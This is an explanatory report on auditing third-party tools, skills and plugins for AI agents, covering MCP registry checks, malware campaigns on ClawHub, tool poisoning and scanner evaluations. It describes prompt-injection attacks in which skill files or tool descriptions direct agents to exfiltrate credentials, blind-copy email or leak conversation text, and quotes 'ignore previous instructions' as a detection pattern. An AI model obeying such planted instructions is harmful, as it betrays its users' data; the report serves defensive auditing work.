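# Auditing the tools and plugins that AI agents install: registries, capability declarations and approval

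## Tools, skills, plugins and the registries that distribute them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by acting on a computer system, such as by reading files, running commands, querying databases or sending messages. The model produces only text, so it acts through tools, which are functions that the surrounding software runs when the model requests them. Companies that sell agents supply some of these tools. Third parties write many others and publish them in public catalogues, where people and sometimes agents find and install them. Auditing a tool means checking what it lets an agent do, whether that matches what its author has declared, and whether the person or organisation running the agent should allow it.

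The host is the application that runs the model, such as a coding assistant or a desktop chat program. It connects the model to its tools and decides whether to ask the user before a tool call. Many hosts connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Claude, GitHub Copilot and Cursor had all adopted MCP by early 2026, according to *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to the protocol (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026).

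### How a model comes to call a tool

An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools over the protocol. When a host connects to a server, it requests a list of these tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and an input schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the arguments the tool accepts. It may also return annotations, which are optional labels such as "read-only". Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the official specification, gives the example of a tool named `get_weather`. The tool is described as providing current weather for a location, and its schema requires a single piece of text, a city name or zip code.

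The host puts this information into the model's context, the text the model uses to generate a reply. Suppose the user asks whether they need an umbrella in New York. The model writes a request to call `get_weather` with "New York" as the location. The host passes the request to the server, which runs its code and returns a line or two of text (72°F, partly cloudy). The host adds that text to the context, and the model answers the user.

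The specification calls this arrangement "model-controlled" because the model decides when a tool fits the request. It also recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call and that hosts make clear which tools the model can reach. Both recommendations are worded with "should", so a host can ignore them and still conform to the specification.

The model never reads the server's code during this exchange. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* that the model therefore has to assume a tool's description matches its code whenever it chooses a tool, and that MCP has no built-in way to verify this. Their example is another weather tool. Its code also saves the city to a local history, updates a profile of the user and reports the query to an analytics service, but its description mentions none of this. The developer may only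 have wanted to improve recommendations, but the model and the user still take the tool for a plain weather lookup.

### Servers, skills and plugins

MCP servers can be local or remote. The host starts a local server as a program on the user's own machine, whereas a remote server runs on its operator's machines and the host reaches it over the network. The specification for Agent Plugins, a packaging format, shows both in one configuration file. The entry for `local-validator` gives a command that launches a program, while the entry for `deployment-api` gives little more than a network address. Both kinds of server look alike to the model, as a set of names, schemas and descriptions, but they differ for an auditor. An auditor who has the local server's package can at least open it, but the remote server's code stays on the operator's machines, and the operator can replace it without changing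 any file on the user's side. OpenAI's *Plugin architecture* lists the ability to update a server independently as one reason for a developer to build one.

A skill is a folder containing an instruction file, `SKILL.md`, and often scripts. Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the format, uses an example named `pdf-processing`. A short header in the file gives that name and a description (the skill extracts text from PDFs, fills in forms and merges files), and the body tells the agent how to do the work. At startup, the agent loads only the name and description of each skill, about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per skill. It loads the whole instruction file once it decides that the skill suits the task, and opens scripts and reference documents only when it needs them.

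The model reads a skill's instructions and carries them out with the tools it already has. A skill's scripts, by contrast, execute as code in the environment where the agent runs its commands, which is the user's laptop for a local coding agent and a virtual machine for a hosted one. In Anthropic's documented design for Claude, the agent runs a script through the command line and receives only the output, so the script's code never enters the context. Here too, the agent may rely on a description without seeing the code, even when both are in the same folder, although an agent with access to the files could read the script.

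A plugin is an installable package that can bundle skills, MCP servers and settings. *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more* (Hou, Wang and Blount, 2026) gives the example of `reports-plugin`, which pairs a skill for writing a summary with the configuration for an MCP server. Together, they might query a company's reporting database and turn the results into a team's weekly summary. The Agent Plugins format, whose first maintainers came from Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel, lets the same plugin work in several hosts.

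Some hosts let plugins contain more than that. A plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can include hooks, which are commands that the host runs automatically at set moments, such as after every file edit. The model does not control whether a hook runs. One plugin can therefore put code in several places: hooks and a local server on the user's machine, skill scripts wherever the agent runs commands, and a remote server at its operator's premises. According to Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, an enabled plugin is part of every session, even if nobody uses it. The names and descriptions of the skills that Claude can invoke stay in the model's context on every turn, and the plugin's servers run during the session.

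A well-formed package guarantees none of this. Hou and colleagues list what the Agent Plugins format omits, including a permission model, a requirement for a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach) and verification of where a package came from. They defend the omissions by arguing that a code editor and a managed enterprise platform have different obligations to their users. That is reasonable, but it leaves the host responsible for all of these protections. The format does require hosts to reject package files that resolve outside the plugin's own folder, but this rule does not confine a program once the plugin has started it.

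People find these packages through registries, or through marketplaces, which are registries meant for browsing. Many registries hold no code. For example, the Model Context Protocol documentation describes an entry in the official MCP Registry that maps "weather v1.2.0" to the package `weather-mcp` on npm, a public repository of JavaScript software. Similarly, a Claude Code marketplace is a file that lists plugins and where to fetch each one. Anthropic notes that adding a marketplace installs nothing; the user then chooses individual plugins to install. The listing a person reads and the code they install may therefore come from two organisations with different checks, and writing a listing is no harder for a malicious author.

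### What installation grants

Most agent tools start with the same access as the user, whereas a new phone app starts with little and has to request the camera or the contacts. Anthropic says of Claude Code plugins that "what the plugin runs, it runs as you". The operating system grants access by user account, so a program that the user's session starts can open whatever the user can. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises hosts to warn users that local servers run with the same privileges as the client, the part of the host that connects to them.

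*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes privilege from authority. Installing a skill gives the session no new privileges, but it gives the skill lasting authority to direct the agent without confirmation for each action. The skill can then reach whatever is within the agent's ambient authority, which is the access a program has because of where it runs.

A newly installed skill can change what an agent does without changing its permissions. For example, a developer's agent may already be able to read every file in the home directory and send data over the network, but never have had a reason to do the two together. The developer then installs a skill for filing bug reports, which tells the agent to attach the machine's configuration files. Some of those files contain passwords, which the agent now sends with its reports. The skill's author may simply have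 been careless.

This account applies less well to remote servers. Their code runs with the server operator's privileges and cannot open the user's files. Their access depends on the arguments the model sends them and on any permissions the user grants, such as permission to read a mailbox. Granting these permissions does expand what the agent can reach, through an account at another service and without any change to the operating system.

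Two older ideas from computer security describe the danger and the usual remedy. Schneider, in *Why MCP security is different*, defines a confused deputy as a privileged service that an attacker tricks into misusing its authority. An agent that follows a stranger's planted instruction with its user's credentials is a confused deputy. Least privilege is the principle that a component should hold only the permissions its task needs. In line with this principle, MCP's security guidance recommends that the host start a local server in a sandbox with minimal access, and that a remote server begin with low-risk read permissions and request more only when an operation needs them.

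### The text and the code

An auditor examines both the text that steers the model and the code that runs. Ordinary software review covers the code, checking for known vulnerabilities in the libraries a program uses, passwords left in files, dangerous commands and unexpected network connections. This works because a programming language has fixed rules, so a line that deletes a file does so whatever else is on the page.

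The effect of a sentence in a tool description depends on the model that reads it, the rest of the context and the host's own rules. Shen and colleagues call the sum of such text the "semantic attack surface", and observe that anyone who can alter any of it can influence the agent without changing a line of code. This text includes the descriptions that input schemas can contain for each argument. Suppose a weather server's developer rewrote the description of the location field to request the city together with the user's last few messages, "for accuracy". MCP is designed so that the host keeps the full conversation and sends servers only what they need, according to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026). A model that followed the rewritten description would still send the server part of the conversation, and a reviewer who compared the old code with the new would find no difference.

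In its security guidance for Claude Code plugin maintainers, Red Hat (2026) ranks prompt injection through skill files (instructions planted in text that the model reads) as the most dangerous way to attack through a plugin. Red Hat adds that no automated defence against it exists, which is too strong if taken literally. Software can at least inspect the text, since Pandey and colleagues had a language model read every file in the skills they studied, including the instructions. The result of such an inspection is still a prediction of how another model will behave in a future session.

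An auditor has to examine a tool's description and code together. In the weather tool that keeps a history, the description is innocuous and the analytics call is routine programming, so the fault shows only when someone compares the two. A skill may also contain no code. A software scanner would then find nothing to test, even though the skill's instructions could have the agent run shell commands.

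### From publication to use

A tool passes through seven steps between its author and an agent's working session, and a different question is worth asking at each.

| Step | What happens | Question for the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | An author uploads a package or puts a remote server online | Who is the author, and can an outsider read the code? |
| Listing | A registry adds an entry with a name, a description and a location | Does the entry lead to the publisher it names, and what does it declare? |
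| Scanning | Software, a language model or a person examines the tool | What could this tool do, and does its description account for all of it? |
| Approval | A user, an administrator or a registry decides to allow it | Does the task justify this much authority, and on what evidence? |
| Installation | The host copies the files or records the server's address | Is this the version the approver saw, and what access does it start with? |
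| Update | The author changes the text, the code or both | What is different, and does the approval still hold? |
| Use | The model calls the tool or follows the skill | Do the agent's actions stay within what the approver allowed? |

In practice, a registry may scan a tool before listing it, afterwards, or never. The MCP Registry leaves scanning to the package repositories that host the code and the marketplaces that reuse its listings. Someone who copies a skill folder from a colleague skips every step before installation. For a person working alone, approval and installation are often a single click. MCP's security guidance requires a host that offers one-click setup of a local server to display the full command it is about to run and wait for explicit consent. This shows the user that `weather-mcp`, for example, is about to start, but not what it will do once it is running.

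How a server is updated depends on where its code runs. A local server installed as a package changes when someone installs a new version, and that person can compare the two versions first, though Schneider doubts that many people do. The operator of a remote server can rewrite its descriptions at any time without the user doing anything. MCP also allows a server's list of tools to change over time, and servers that have declared support for change notifications should send one when it does.

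At the last step, the specification advises hosts to show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, so that private data isn't sent unnoticed. For the weather tool, the user would see a prompt containing "New York", along with any of their messages that the model had added to the request. The prompt would not reveal the history file or the analytics report, because the server's code produces those after the user approves the call.

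## What public registries check and what has got past them

The official MCP Registry checks who is publishing a server and leaves others to judge what the server does. The protocol's maintainers launched the registry in preview on 8 September 2025, with backing from companies including Anthropic, GitHub and Microsoft. Model Context Protocol (2025) described the entries as "self-reported information" for marketplaces to refine before passing it to users. The registry was still in preview in late November 2026, when the Model Context Protocol documentation warned that its data might be reset before general release.

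### Publishing a server in the MCP Registry

A developer begins by writing a file called `server.json`, which gives the server's unique name, a description, its location and the settings that start it. The location is a package on a repository such as npm for a local server, or a web address for a remote one. The registry limits the length and characters of the free-text fields, but the description is the developer's own account.

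The name must start with a prefix, or namespace, that the developer can prove they control. In the documentation's example, the GitHub user alice publishes `io.github.alice/weather-server`. She proves that the account is hers by running the registry's command-line program, which prints a code, and entering that code on GitHub's website.

A company can use its web domain instead, so whoever controls example.com can publish under `com.example`. The company generates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private key secret, and puts the public key in a DNS record (an entry in the domain's public settings) or in a file at a fixed address on its website. At login, the company's software signs a timestamp with the private key, and the registry fetches the public key to check the signature. An outsider would need access to the domain's settings or website to pass this check.

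A GitHub organisation may have hundreds of members, and any of them could once publish under its name and overwrite the servers already there. The registry now allows only the organisation's owners to do this. A stolen owner's login is still a risk, because the Model Context Protocol guide to automated publishing warns that the resulting token can replace any server under the organisation's name.

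The developer must also show a connection to the package. The registry entry links to the package, and for most package types the package must contain the server's registered name. Model Context Protocol's *Package Types* specifies where the name goes: in a field in an npm package, in a label on a Docker image, or in the README file of a package on PyPI, the main repository for Python software, where the author may hide it in a comment. If a stranger tries to list Alice's weather package as `io.github.mallory/weather-server`, the attempt fails because the package contains the name of Alice's server, and only someone who can release a new version of the package can change that.

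The check is weaker for MCPB files, which are ready-built bundles that users download from GitHub or GitLab. The download URL must contain "mcp", and `server.json` must include a SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Neither requirement ties the bundle to the server's name. The registry doesn't verify the hash, though hosts do before installation. A remote server has no package to inspect, and the registry accepts it, open-source or not, as long as the public can reach it.

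According to Model Context Protocol's *Registry CLI Tool*, when the developer runs the publish command, the program checks the package and then the developer's right to use the name. If both checks pass, the entry goes live.

### What proof of identity shows

These checks confirm that the publisher controlled a particular GitHub account or domain when they published and, for most package types, the package as well. A criminal can't publish under `com.microsoft` without breaking into Microsoft's systems, and a user who already trusts Alice can tell her server from an imitation with the same title. If a server turns out to be harmful, investigators also have an account or domain to start from.

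The checks don't establish whether a publisher is honest. Anyone can open a GitHub account or buy a domain, so someone who opens an account to publish malware passes every check without lying. They also don't cover the code. According to the documentation, a publisher's GitHub token needs no access to their repositories because the registry "never reads or writes your code". A user could also misread the name, since `io.github.a1ice` would be as valid as `io.github.alice` if somebody held the `a1ice` account.

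After publication, the registry's maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work, under the Model Context Protocol moderation policy. Spam includes a server submitted repeatedly under different names, or one whose description is marketing copy unrelated to what it does. The maintainers leave up buggy servers, duplicates and even servers with security vulnerabilities. They advise people who use the data to assume "minimal-to-no moderation", because the project has few moderators.

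Relying on package repositories and marketplaces to do the scanning leaves gaps at both stages. Package repositories do scan for malware, but *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which 74.8% of malicious PyPI packages reached users. The MCP Registry's maintainers expect marketplaces to copy its data regularly, perhaps once an hour, and expect hosts to read those marketplaces rather than the registry itself. When the maintainers remove a server, they normally mark it "deleted" but leave its details available through the registry's API. A marketplace that copied the entry but ignored the mark would keep offering the server.

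### ClawHub and skillsmp

ClawHub is the public marketplace for OpenClaw, an agent that people often connect to their email, calendars and messaging accounts. It stores the skill files themselves, so its operators can examine what users will install. Published accounts disagree on whether the operators examine a skill before it becomes available. ClawHub's documentation shows that the rule changed during 2026, which explains most of the disagreement.

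OpenClaw's *ClawHub* (2026), a document dated 2 February, lists the steps from upload to storage to indexing for search, with no scan among them. Later that month OpenClaw began sending every skill to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, but the scan ran after publication. ClawHub blocked downloads of any skill that VirusTotal judged malicious, left suspicious ones available with a warning, and rescanned the catalogue daily.

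On 1 June OpenClaw announced that every skill now passed a verification gate before publication. But on 11 June, OpenClaw's *Publishing* documentation stated only that new releases "may" stay out of the normal install and download pages until review finished, and the OpenClaw page still had that wording on 8 July. By 25 November, the page stated that a new release remains pending, and nobody can find, install or download it until the security checks pass. ClawHub doesn't publish a release if the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or time out.

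ClawHub now screens skills before publication, which it did not do in early February. It is less certain that this screening covered every skill from June onwards.

A skill can get through this check and still carry a warning. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* lists the possible results as Pass, Review, Warn and Malicious, and tells users not to install anything marked Malicious. A skill that publishes posts for its user may receive the much milder Review label simply because it acts with the authority of the user's account. The audit assesses whether a skill's power is expected, disclosed and proportionate, so a powerful skill can be acceptable. OpenClaw also warns that a Pass is no guarantee.

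Users can report skills that look unsafe or impersonate someone. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, moderators can then hide the listing, hold the publisher's future releases for review, or ban the account.

skillsmp has no comparable publication step. It is an index that finds skills by crawling public repositories on GitHub, so an author may appear in it without submitting anything. Liu and colleagues, who collected its listings in January 2026, report that neither skillsmp nor skills.rest, a similar index, had central vetting. An index of this kind can drop a harmful skill from its search results, but the files stay on GitHub unless the owner or GitHub removes them.

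### What got in

Koi, a security company, audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub in early 2026, when the catalogue was weeks old. Koi (2026) found 341 malicious skills and attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Oren Yomtov, who led the audit, worked with his own OpenClaw bot and validated every finding himself. Koi sells protection against this kind of software, but it published the name of every skill it counted, so others could check the list.

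More than a hundred of the ClawHavoc skills for OpenClaw posed as cryptocurrency tools, and others as tools for YouTube summaries, stock prices or automatic updates. The instructions looked professional, but under "Prerequisites" they told the user to install a helper program first. Windows users got a link to a password-protected ZIP file, which antivirus software could not scan. Mac users got a link to a page with a command to paste into the Terminal. That command downloaded a script, which then downloaded Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects saved passwords, browser data and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

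An ordinary-looking installation guide linked to malware hosted outside the skill, so checking the uploaded files for known malware would have found little.

The six skills outside the campaign worked differently. Two searched a prediction market as promised, but their working code also contained a backdoor, around line 180, that ran when the user searched. Another, `rankaj`, appeared to be a weather tool but read the bot's credentials file and sent the contents to an outside address.

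By 16 February the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills and Koi's count had risen to 824. The new finds included fake security scanners. Even with scanning in place, Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills between February and May that ClawHub had not blocked. Two of them used the same fake-prerequisite trick as ClawHavoc. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts. These cases predate the gate announced in June, so they are evidence only about the earlier practice of scanning after publication.

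Liu and colleagues studied a much larger collection and set a stricter standard of proof. They gathered 98,380 skills, 73,193 from skillsmp and the rest from skills.rest. They searched the scripts for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that reads passwords or code that downloads and runs another program, and used a language model to look for hostile instructions in the text. This left 4,287 candidates.

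The researchers then ran each candidate in an isolated container for up to 60 seconds, with fake passwords and keys as bait, and recorded its network traffic and file access. They found suspicious behaviour in 762 candidates. Two researchers independently reviewed each of the 762 and called a skill malicious only if both judged it at least probably malicious. They confirmed 157. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools with alarming functions, such as password managers and software for testing a network's defences.

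One actor had produced 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%) from a single template. Each imitated a different brand, in fields from finance to healthcare, and included the line "Your credentials, your choice" while installing a script from the attacker's server. Another attacker copied a legitimate skill for making presentations and added three lines to its 484, telling the agent to run a "backup" script that uploaded the user's file to a stranger.

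Some malicious skills relied on instructions alone. One email skill instructed the agent to blind-copy every message to an outside address without asking the user or mentioning it in conversation. Liu and colleagues found 632 separate malicious elements in the 157 skills, 84.2% of them in `SKILL.md`, the instruction file. A registry that scanned only scripts would have missed most of these elements.

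The count of 157 malicious skills is a minimum, and possibly a very low one. Liu and colleagues re-examined 413 skills, a tenth of the candidates they had not confirmed, and classed 1.9% as attacks they had missed because the attacks needed several sessions to unfold. If that rate held for all 4,130 unconfirmed candidates, it would add about 80 skills, roughly half the number they confirmed. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that had not fired within the minute allowed. The researchers don't establish how many of those triggers would have done harm, so they can't estimate the full total.

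The registries removed or stopped listing all 157 after the researchers reported them, which was too late for people who had already installed one.

### Why the published rates differ

Snyk, another security company, examined the full ClawHub catalogue and the 100 most-used skills on a third marketplace, skills.sh. Its paper, *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), reports 76 confirmed malicious payloads among 3,984 skills. At least eight of the malicious skills were still available on ClawHub at publication. A separate ClawHub audit, *ClawdPwned*, classified 49 of 2,556 skills as likely malicious.

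Set side by side, the audits put the malicious share anywhere from 0.16% to 11.9%.

| Audit | Catalogue | Skills examined | Flagged as risky | Judged malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | ClawHub, early 2026 | 2,857 | not reported | 341 (11.9%) |
| Koi, update | ClawHub, 16 February 2026 | over 10,700 | not reported | 824 (about 7.7%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | ClawHub and the skills.sh top 100, February 2026 | 3,984 | 534 (13.4%) | 76 (1.9%) |
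| *ClawdPwned* | ClawHub | 2,556 | not reported | 49 (1.9%) |
| Liu and colleagues | skillsmp and skills.rest, January 2026 | 98,380 | 4,287 (4.4%) | 157 (0.16%) |
| OpenClaw | ClawHub, June 2026 | 67,453 | 25,504 (37.8%) | 206 (0.3%) |

Much of the confusion comes from mixing up flagged skills with those confirmed as malicious. Snyk's scanners raised at least one critical warning for 13.4% of skills, and its researchers confirmed 1.9% by hand. Quoting 13.4% as the malware rate overstates Snyk's result sevenfold. The gap between flagged and confirmed skills is even wider for OpenClaw, because its "suspicious" verdict covered more than a third of the catalogue.

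The criteria for confirming that a skill is malicious also differ. Liu and colleagues required a skill to misbehave in a container within a minute, whereas Koi counted skills whose instructions led the user to malware. A ClawHavoc skill that relied on a person following its download link might have failed the stricter test.

Copies make up a large share of the malicious skills found. Excluding the 335 ClawHavoc skills, Koi's audit found six malicious skills among 2,857, or 0.2%. Without the 85 brand imitations, the rate Liu and colleagues found halves to about 0.07%. Both ways of counting are valid. Every copy matters to a person browsing the catalogue, who could install any of them, but a researcher estimating the number of attackers should count each campaign once.

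Snyk confirmed 76 malicious skills on a marketplace where Koi had found 341 at about the same time. Copies don't explain the difference, because Snyk merged only versions of a skill that shared an author and a name. It counted skills separately when they reappeared under new names, as the ClawHavoc skills did. Perhaps Snyk's researchers confirmed only the clearest of the 534 skills with critical warnings. Neither company explains why its number differs from the other's.

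The catalogues also draw on different authors. An index of GitHub includes thousands of skills that developers may have written for their own use, while ClawHub in its first weeks let anyone publish skills to users who had connected their agents to financial accounts. Snyk found no critical problems in the skills.sh top 100, which suggests that popularity filters out some bad skills. But Snyk advises against relying on popularity, because attackers can inflate download counts and some malicious skills were downloaded many times before they were removed.

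Every rate also goes out of date almost immediately. Koi's count of malicious skills more than doubled in the first half of February, but their share fell because the catalogue grew even faster. When Liu and colleagues looked again later in 2026, they found 12.6 times as many skills as in January. OpenClaw's low June rate followed months of blocking and bans, so it is not evidence that Koi exaggerated in February. Unit 42 also cites an estimate by the antivirus company Bitdefender that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the platform's first few weeks were malicious.

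These percentages don't measure the chance that a particular user will install something harmful, which depends on which skills people choose. The audits count every skill equally, whether it has ten thousand users or none.

### Borrowed names

Name squatting means registering a name that people will mistake for someone else's. Koi counted 29 ClawHavoc skills that imitated ClawHub's own name, including `clawwhub` and `cllawhub`, which users could reach by mistyping it. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a skill that used the exact name `clawhub` and posed as the official program for managing skills. ClawHub removed it on 3 February 2026, but a variant named `clawdhub1` was still up when Snyk wrote and had nearly 100 installations.

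Scope squatting targets the part of a package name that identifies its owner, such as `@openclaw` in `@openclaw/dronzer`. A stranger who could publish under that scope would appear to be OpenClaw. ClawHub now rejects a plugin if its scope doesn't match the account publishing it, much as the MCP Registry ties names to accounts and domains. ClawHub also refuses topic labels such as "official", "verified" and "trusted" on skills.

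The protection depends on whether the publisher has a rightful claim to the scope. The MCP Registry can check whether a publisher controls a domain name, because domain ownership is established outside the registry. On ClawHub, someone else may already hold the handle a company wants, and the company then has to send staff public proof that it is the rightful owner. Neither registry's rule stops a publisher from using a brand in a skill's title or description with the publisher's real handle shown beside it, and most of the 85 brand imitations would have needed only that.

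A familiar name also helped `postmark-mcp`, an npm package that came to light in September 2025. It let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service, but Postmark had not made it. Early versions worked as expected. A later release added a line of code that blind-copied every outgoing message to an address the developer controlled. Because the developer controlled the package, it could have passed the MCP Registry's ownership check under the developer's own account name. Reviewing the early versions would not have caught the change either, which is a problem for how updates are approved.

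### Tool poisoning

The line added to `postmark-mcp` was code, so a reviewer could find it by reading the new version. An MCP server can also carry an attack in its tool descriptions. The security company Invariant Labs named this "tool poisoning" in its *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025). The server's author hides instructions to the model in a tool's description, which the model reads but the user normally doesn't. Invariant Labs listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Zapier and the code editor Cursor among the providers whose products were susceptible.

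*MCP Security Notification* (Downes, 2025) summarises a demonstration that used a local server to make the model extract the user's private keys and send them to an attacker's email address. The poisoned text takes effect as soon as it enters the model's context, so even when the user asks for something unrelated, the model can follow the hidden instruction using a trusted tool from another server. A weather server that asks for the user's recent messages "for accuracy" would be a mild case of this attack.

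Beurer-Kellner (2025), in a companion post to the Invariant report, argues that tool descriptions need the same scrutiny as untrusted code. The MCP Registry's publication checks do not cover them. `server.json` describes the server but not its individual tools, so anyone who wants to read the descriptions before a model does has to download the package or connect to the server and request them.

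## How scanners assess a tool before it is installed

A scanner takes a tool's files and returns a list of findings, usually with a severity for each and an overall verdict. Registries run scanners on what authors submit, and users can run one on a downloaded folder. Most published scanner tests cover skills, because anyone can download a skill's files. For a remote MCP server, a scanner can examine only the tool descriptions and the server's replies.

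A good scanner catches most malicious tools and flags few harmless ones. Each of the main methods tends to do one of these well and the other poorly.

### Signatures and patterns

The oldest method compares files with records of known malware. VirusTotal scans a skill's files with about seventy antivirus engines, checks web addresses against reputation services, and reports how many engines flagged the files. A match is usually strong evidence of malware. But the method misses malware that nobody has reported yet, and it has little to match when the harmful part is an ordinary English sentence, such as one telling the agent to copy every email to a stranger.

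Pattern matching relies on rules written in advance. A rule might flag a command that downloads a program and runs it immediately, or the phrase "ignore previous instructions". ClawHub has its own pattern-matching engine, which takes about a twentieth of a second per skill. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested a version rebuilt from the engine's source code, alongside five other scanners, on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. ClawHub's engine blocked none of the harmless skills, but only 7.4% of the malicious ones. SkillScan-Security, a community project with much broader rules, caught 85.1% of the malicious skills but also blocked half of the harmless ones.

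Both kinds of error arise because a rule matches wording regardless of its purpose. One malicious skill in the test contained plain-English instructions for the user to download a program and run it, so there was no command for a rule to match. SkillScan-Security misclassified an ordinary JavaScript function declaration as code that runs other code.

### Static code analysis

Static analysis examines a program without running it. One form, data-flow analysis, starts where the program reads something sensitive, such as a password file, and follows the value from variable to variable to see whether it leaves the machine. Simple pattern matching would not connect the line that reads a password to a distant line that sends it. Cisco's Skill Scanner traces data this way in shell and Python code, and looks for suspicious combinations of behaviour across files.

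The analysis can use only what is visible before the program runs. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) applies program analysis to a skill's instructions as well as its code. Its analyser, for example, can recognise a well-known location for credentials, but may miss secrets stored at a location the program computes while running.

In tests by Yang and colleagues, Cisco's scanner in static mode caught 36.1% of the malicious skills and wrongly blocked 12.0% of the harmless ones. It caught only 7.5% of a set whose attacks were written in ordinary language, but 96.8% of that set when the researchers added a language model.

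### A language model as reviewer

The simplest way to use a language model is to put the whole skill into one prompt and ask for security findings, as Cisco's scanner does. AI-Infra-Guard, from the Chinese technology company Tencent, uses an agent that explores the files, compares the instructions with the code, and then reviews its own findings and discards the weak ones. SkillSpector, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, combines fixed rules with three specialised model prompts, then uses another model pass to check each finding against the files. It adds up the severities of the remaining findings and returns a verdict of "do not install" if the total exceeds a set limit.

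SkillSpector builds on the method of Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026). *Agent Skills in the Wild*, their paper, found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 31,132 skills. "Vulnerability" here covers deliberate attacks, careless code and merely dangerous patterns, because the method could not reliably separate the three. SkillSpector's warnings are similarly broad, and many concern exposure (the harm a skill's powers would allow) rather than malice. Yang and colleagues collected SkillSpector's reports on about 84,500 ClawHub skills and found that 45.8% had a "do not install" verdict.

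Skill-vetter, a set of audit instructions for a coding agent, performed best in the study's tests, though no registry in the study used it. With the open-weight model Qwen3.6, it caught 93.0% of the malicious skills and wrongly blocked 6.3% of the harmless ones. With GPT-5.4, the same instructions wrongly blocked 30.8% of the harmless skills, so the choice of model mattered a great deal.

The researchers read the scanners' reports to find out why the scanners made mistakes. Access to credentials or local settings accounted for 36% of the false findings they examined. For example, a scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending an access key to the company that had issued it, which is how the skill logs in. Scanners are also poor at judging whether a skill's description matches its code.

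When a scanner with a language model missed an attack, it had usually detected the harmful part but rated it too low or dismissed it. This accounted for 64% to 90% of the misses, depending on the scanner. Skill-vetter's most common reason was that the package contained no code to carry out the harmful instruction. That is a poor reason, because the agent can carry out the instruction with the tools it already has.

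Verdicts also change between runs. The researchers ran each scanner three times on an especially hard set of skills from public registries. AI-Infra-Guard's verdict changed for 64.3% of them and SkillSpector's for 57.4%. Both scanners were more consistent on most of the other sets, but a single verdict from either is weak evidence about a borderline skill.

Scanning cost between $0.0004 and $0.55 per skill, depending on the scanner and the model, or $40 to $55,000 for a catalogue of 100,000 skills. The expensive combinations were no more accurate than the cheap ones.

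### Attention patterns

A language model's attention weights determine how strongly each word or piece of a word influences how the model processes the others. Researchers have used these weights to detect prompt injection by checking whether a model is treating data as instructions. This method does not work for skills, because they consist entirely of instructions.

*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) describes a program that uses a language model's attention only to choose which passages of a skill to examine more closely. The program splits the skill into headings, paragraphs, list items and code blocks, then gives the skill to a small language model with a prompt to understand the operational instructions. For each token in the skill, the program averages the attention that token receives from the tokens at the end of the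 prompt, across the model's last four layers. It adds up these averages within each passage and sends the five highest-scoring passages to a stronger model, which estimates how likely each is to contain a malicious instruction. If any estimate exceeds a threshold, the program flags the skill.

The method assumes that an injected instruction works only if the model attends to it, so an effective attack should rank near the top. In a laboratory test of 141 skills, 21 of them malicious, the program caught 52.4% of the malicious skills using five passages and 57.1% using ten, with no false alarms. In most of the misses, the stronger model had received the harmful passage and cleared it.

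The researchers then scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces. They estimate that the stronger model cost $34, compared with $76 for having it read every skill in full. Two of the researchers reviewed 359 flagged skills and confirmed 131 as malicious. Another 80 were tools for security testing, 27 were false alarms, and the reviewers could not agree on the remaining 121. The reported precision of 83% counts only the confirmed malicious skills and the false alarms. The confirmed malicious skills make up 36% of all the skills reviewed.

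On a smaller reviewed sample, the program caught 62 of 65 malicious skills, SkillSpector caught 13 and Cisco's scanner caught 10. This comparison favours the new method because the sample included only skills flagged by either the program or the same model reading the full text, which excluded any attack that only SkillSpector could detect. The method also doesn't target separate script files, and it assesses each skill alone, so it can miss harm from one skill telling the agent to install another.

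### Sandbox runs

A sandbox run tests what a tool does instead of predicting it. The tester installs the tool in a sandbox, often with fake passwords as bait, and asks an agent to perform the tool's advertised task. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) describes a system that records the agent's attempted actions, the processes it starts, its network traffic and file changes. The system keeps these records separate from the agent's account, because the agent may mention a command it skipped, and that mention is not evidence that the command ran.

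If a skill sends a planted password to an unknown server, there is little doubt that it is unsafe. A clean run is less informative because it covers only what the agent did during that run. To cover more behavior, Liu and colleagues ran each skill three to five times with different inputs, in tests lasting one minute. Even so, most of the unconfirmed skills they re-examined contained triggers that had not fired.

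Running every tool in a sandbox takes a lot of resources, so researchers usually filter first. As Pandey and colleagues point out, Liu and colleagues ran only the skills that a first pass had marked as suspicious. Any attack that the first pass missed was therefore never run in the sandbox.

### MalSkillBench

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used sandbox runs to build a test for scanners. The test contains 3,944 malicious skills: 703 found in the wild, 3,214 written by a language model, and 27 from the scanners' own test suites. For comparison, it also includes 4,000 of ClawHub's most downloaded skills, which were treated as harmless.

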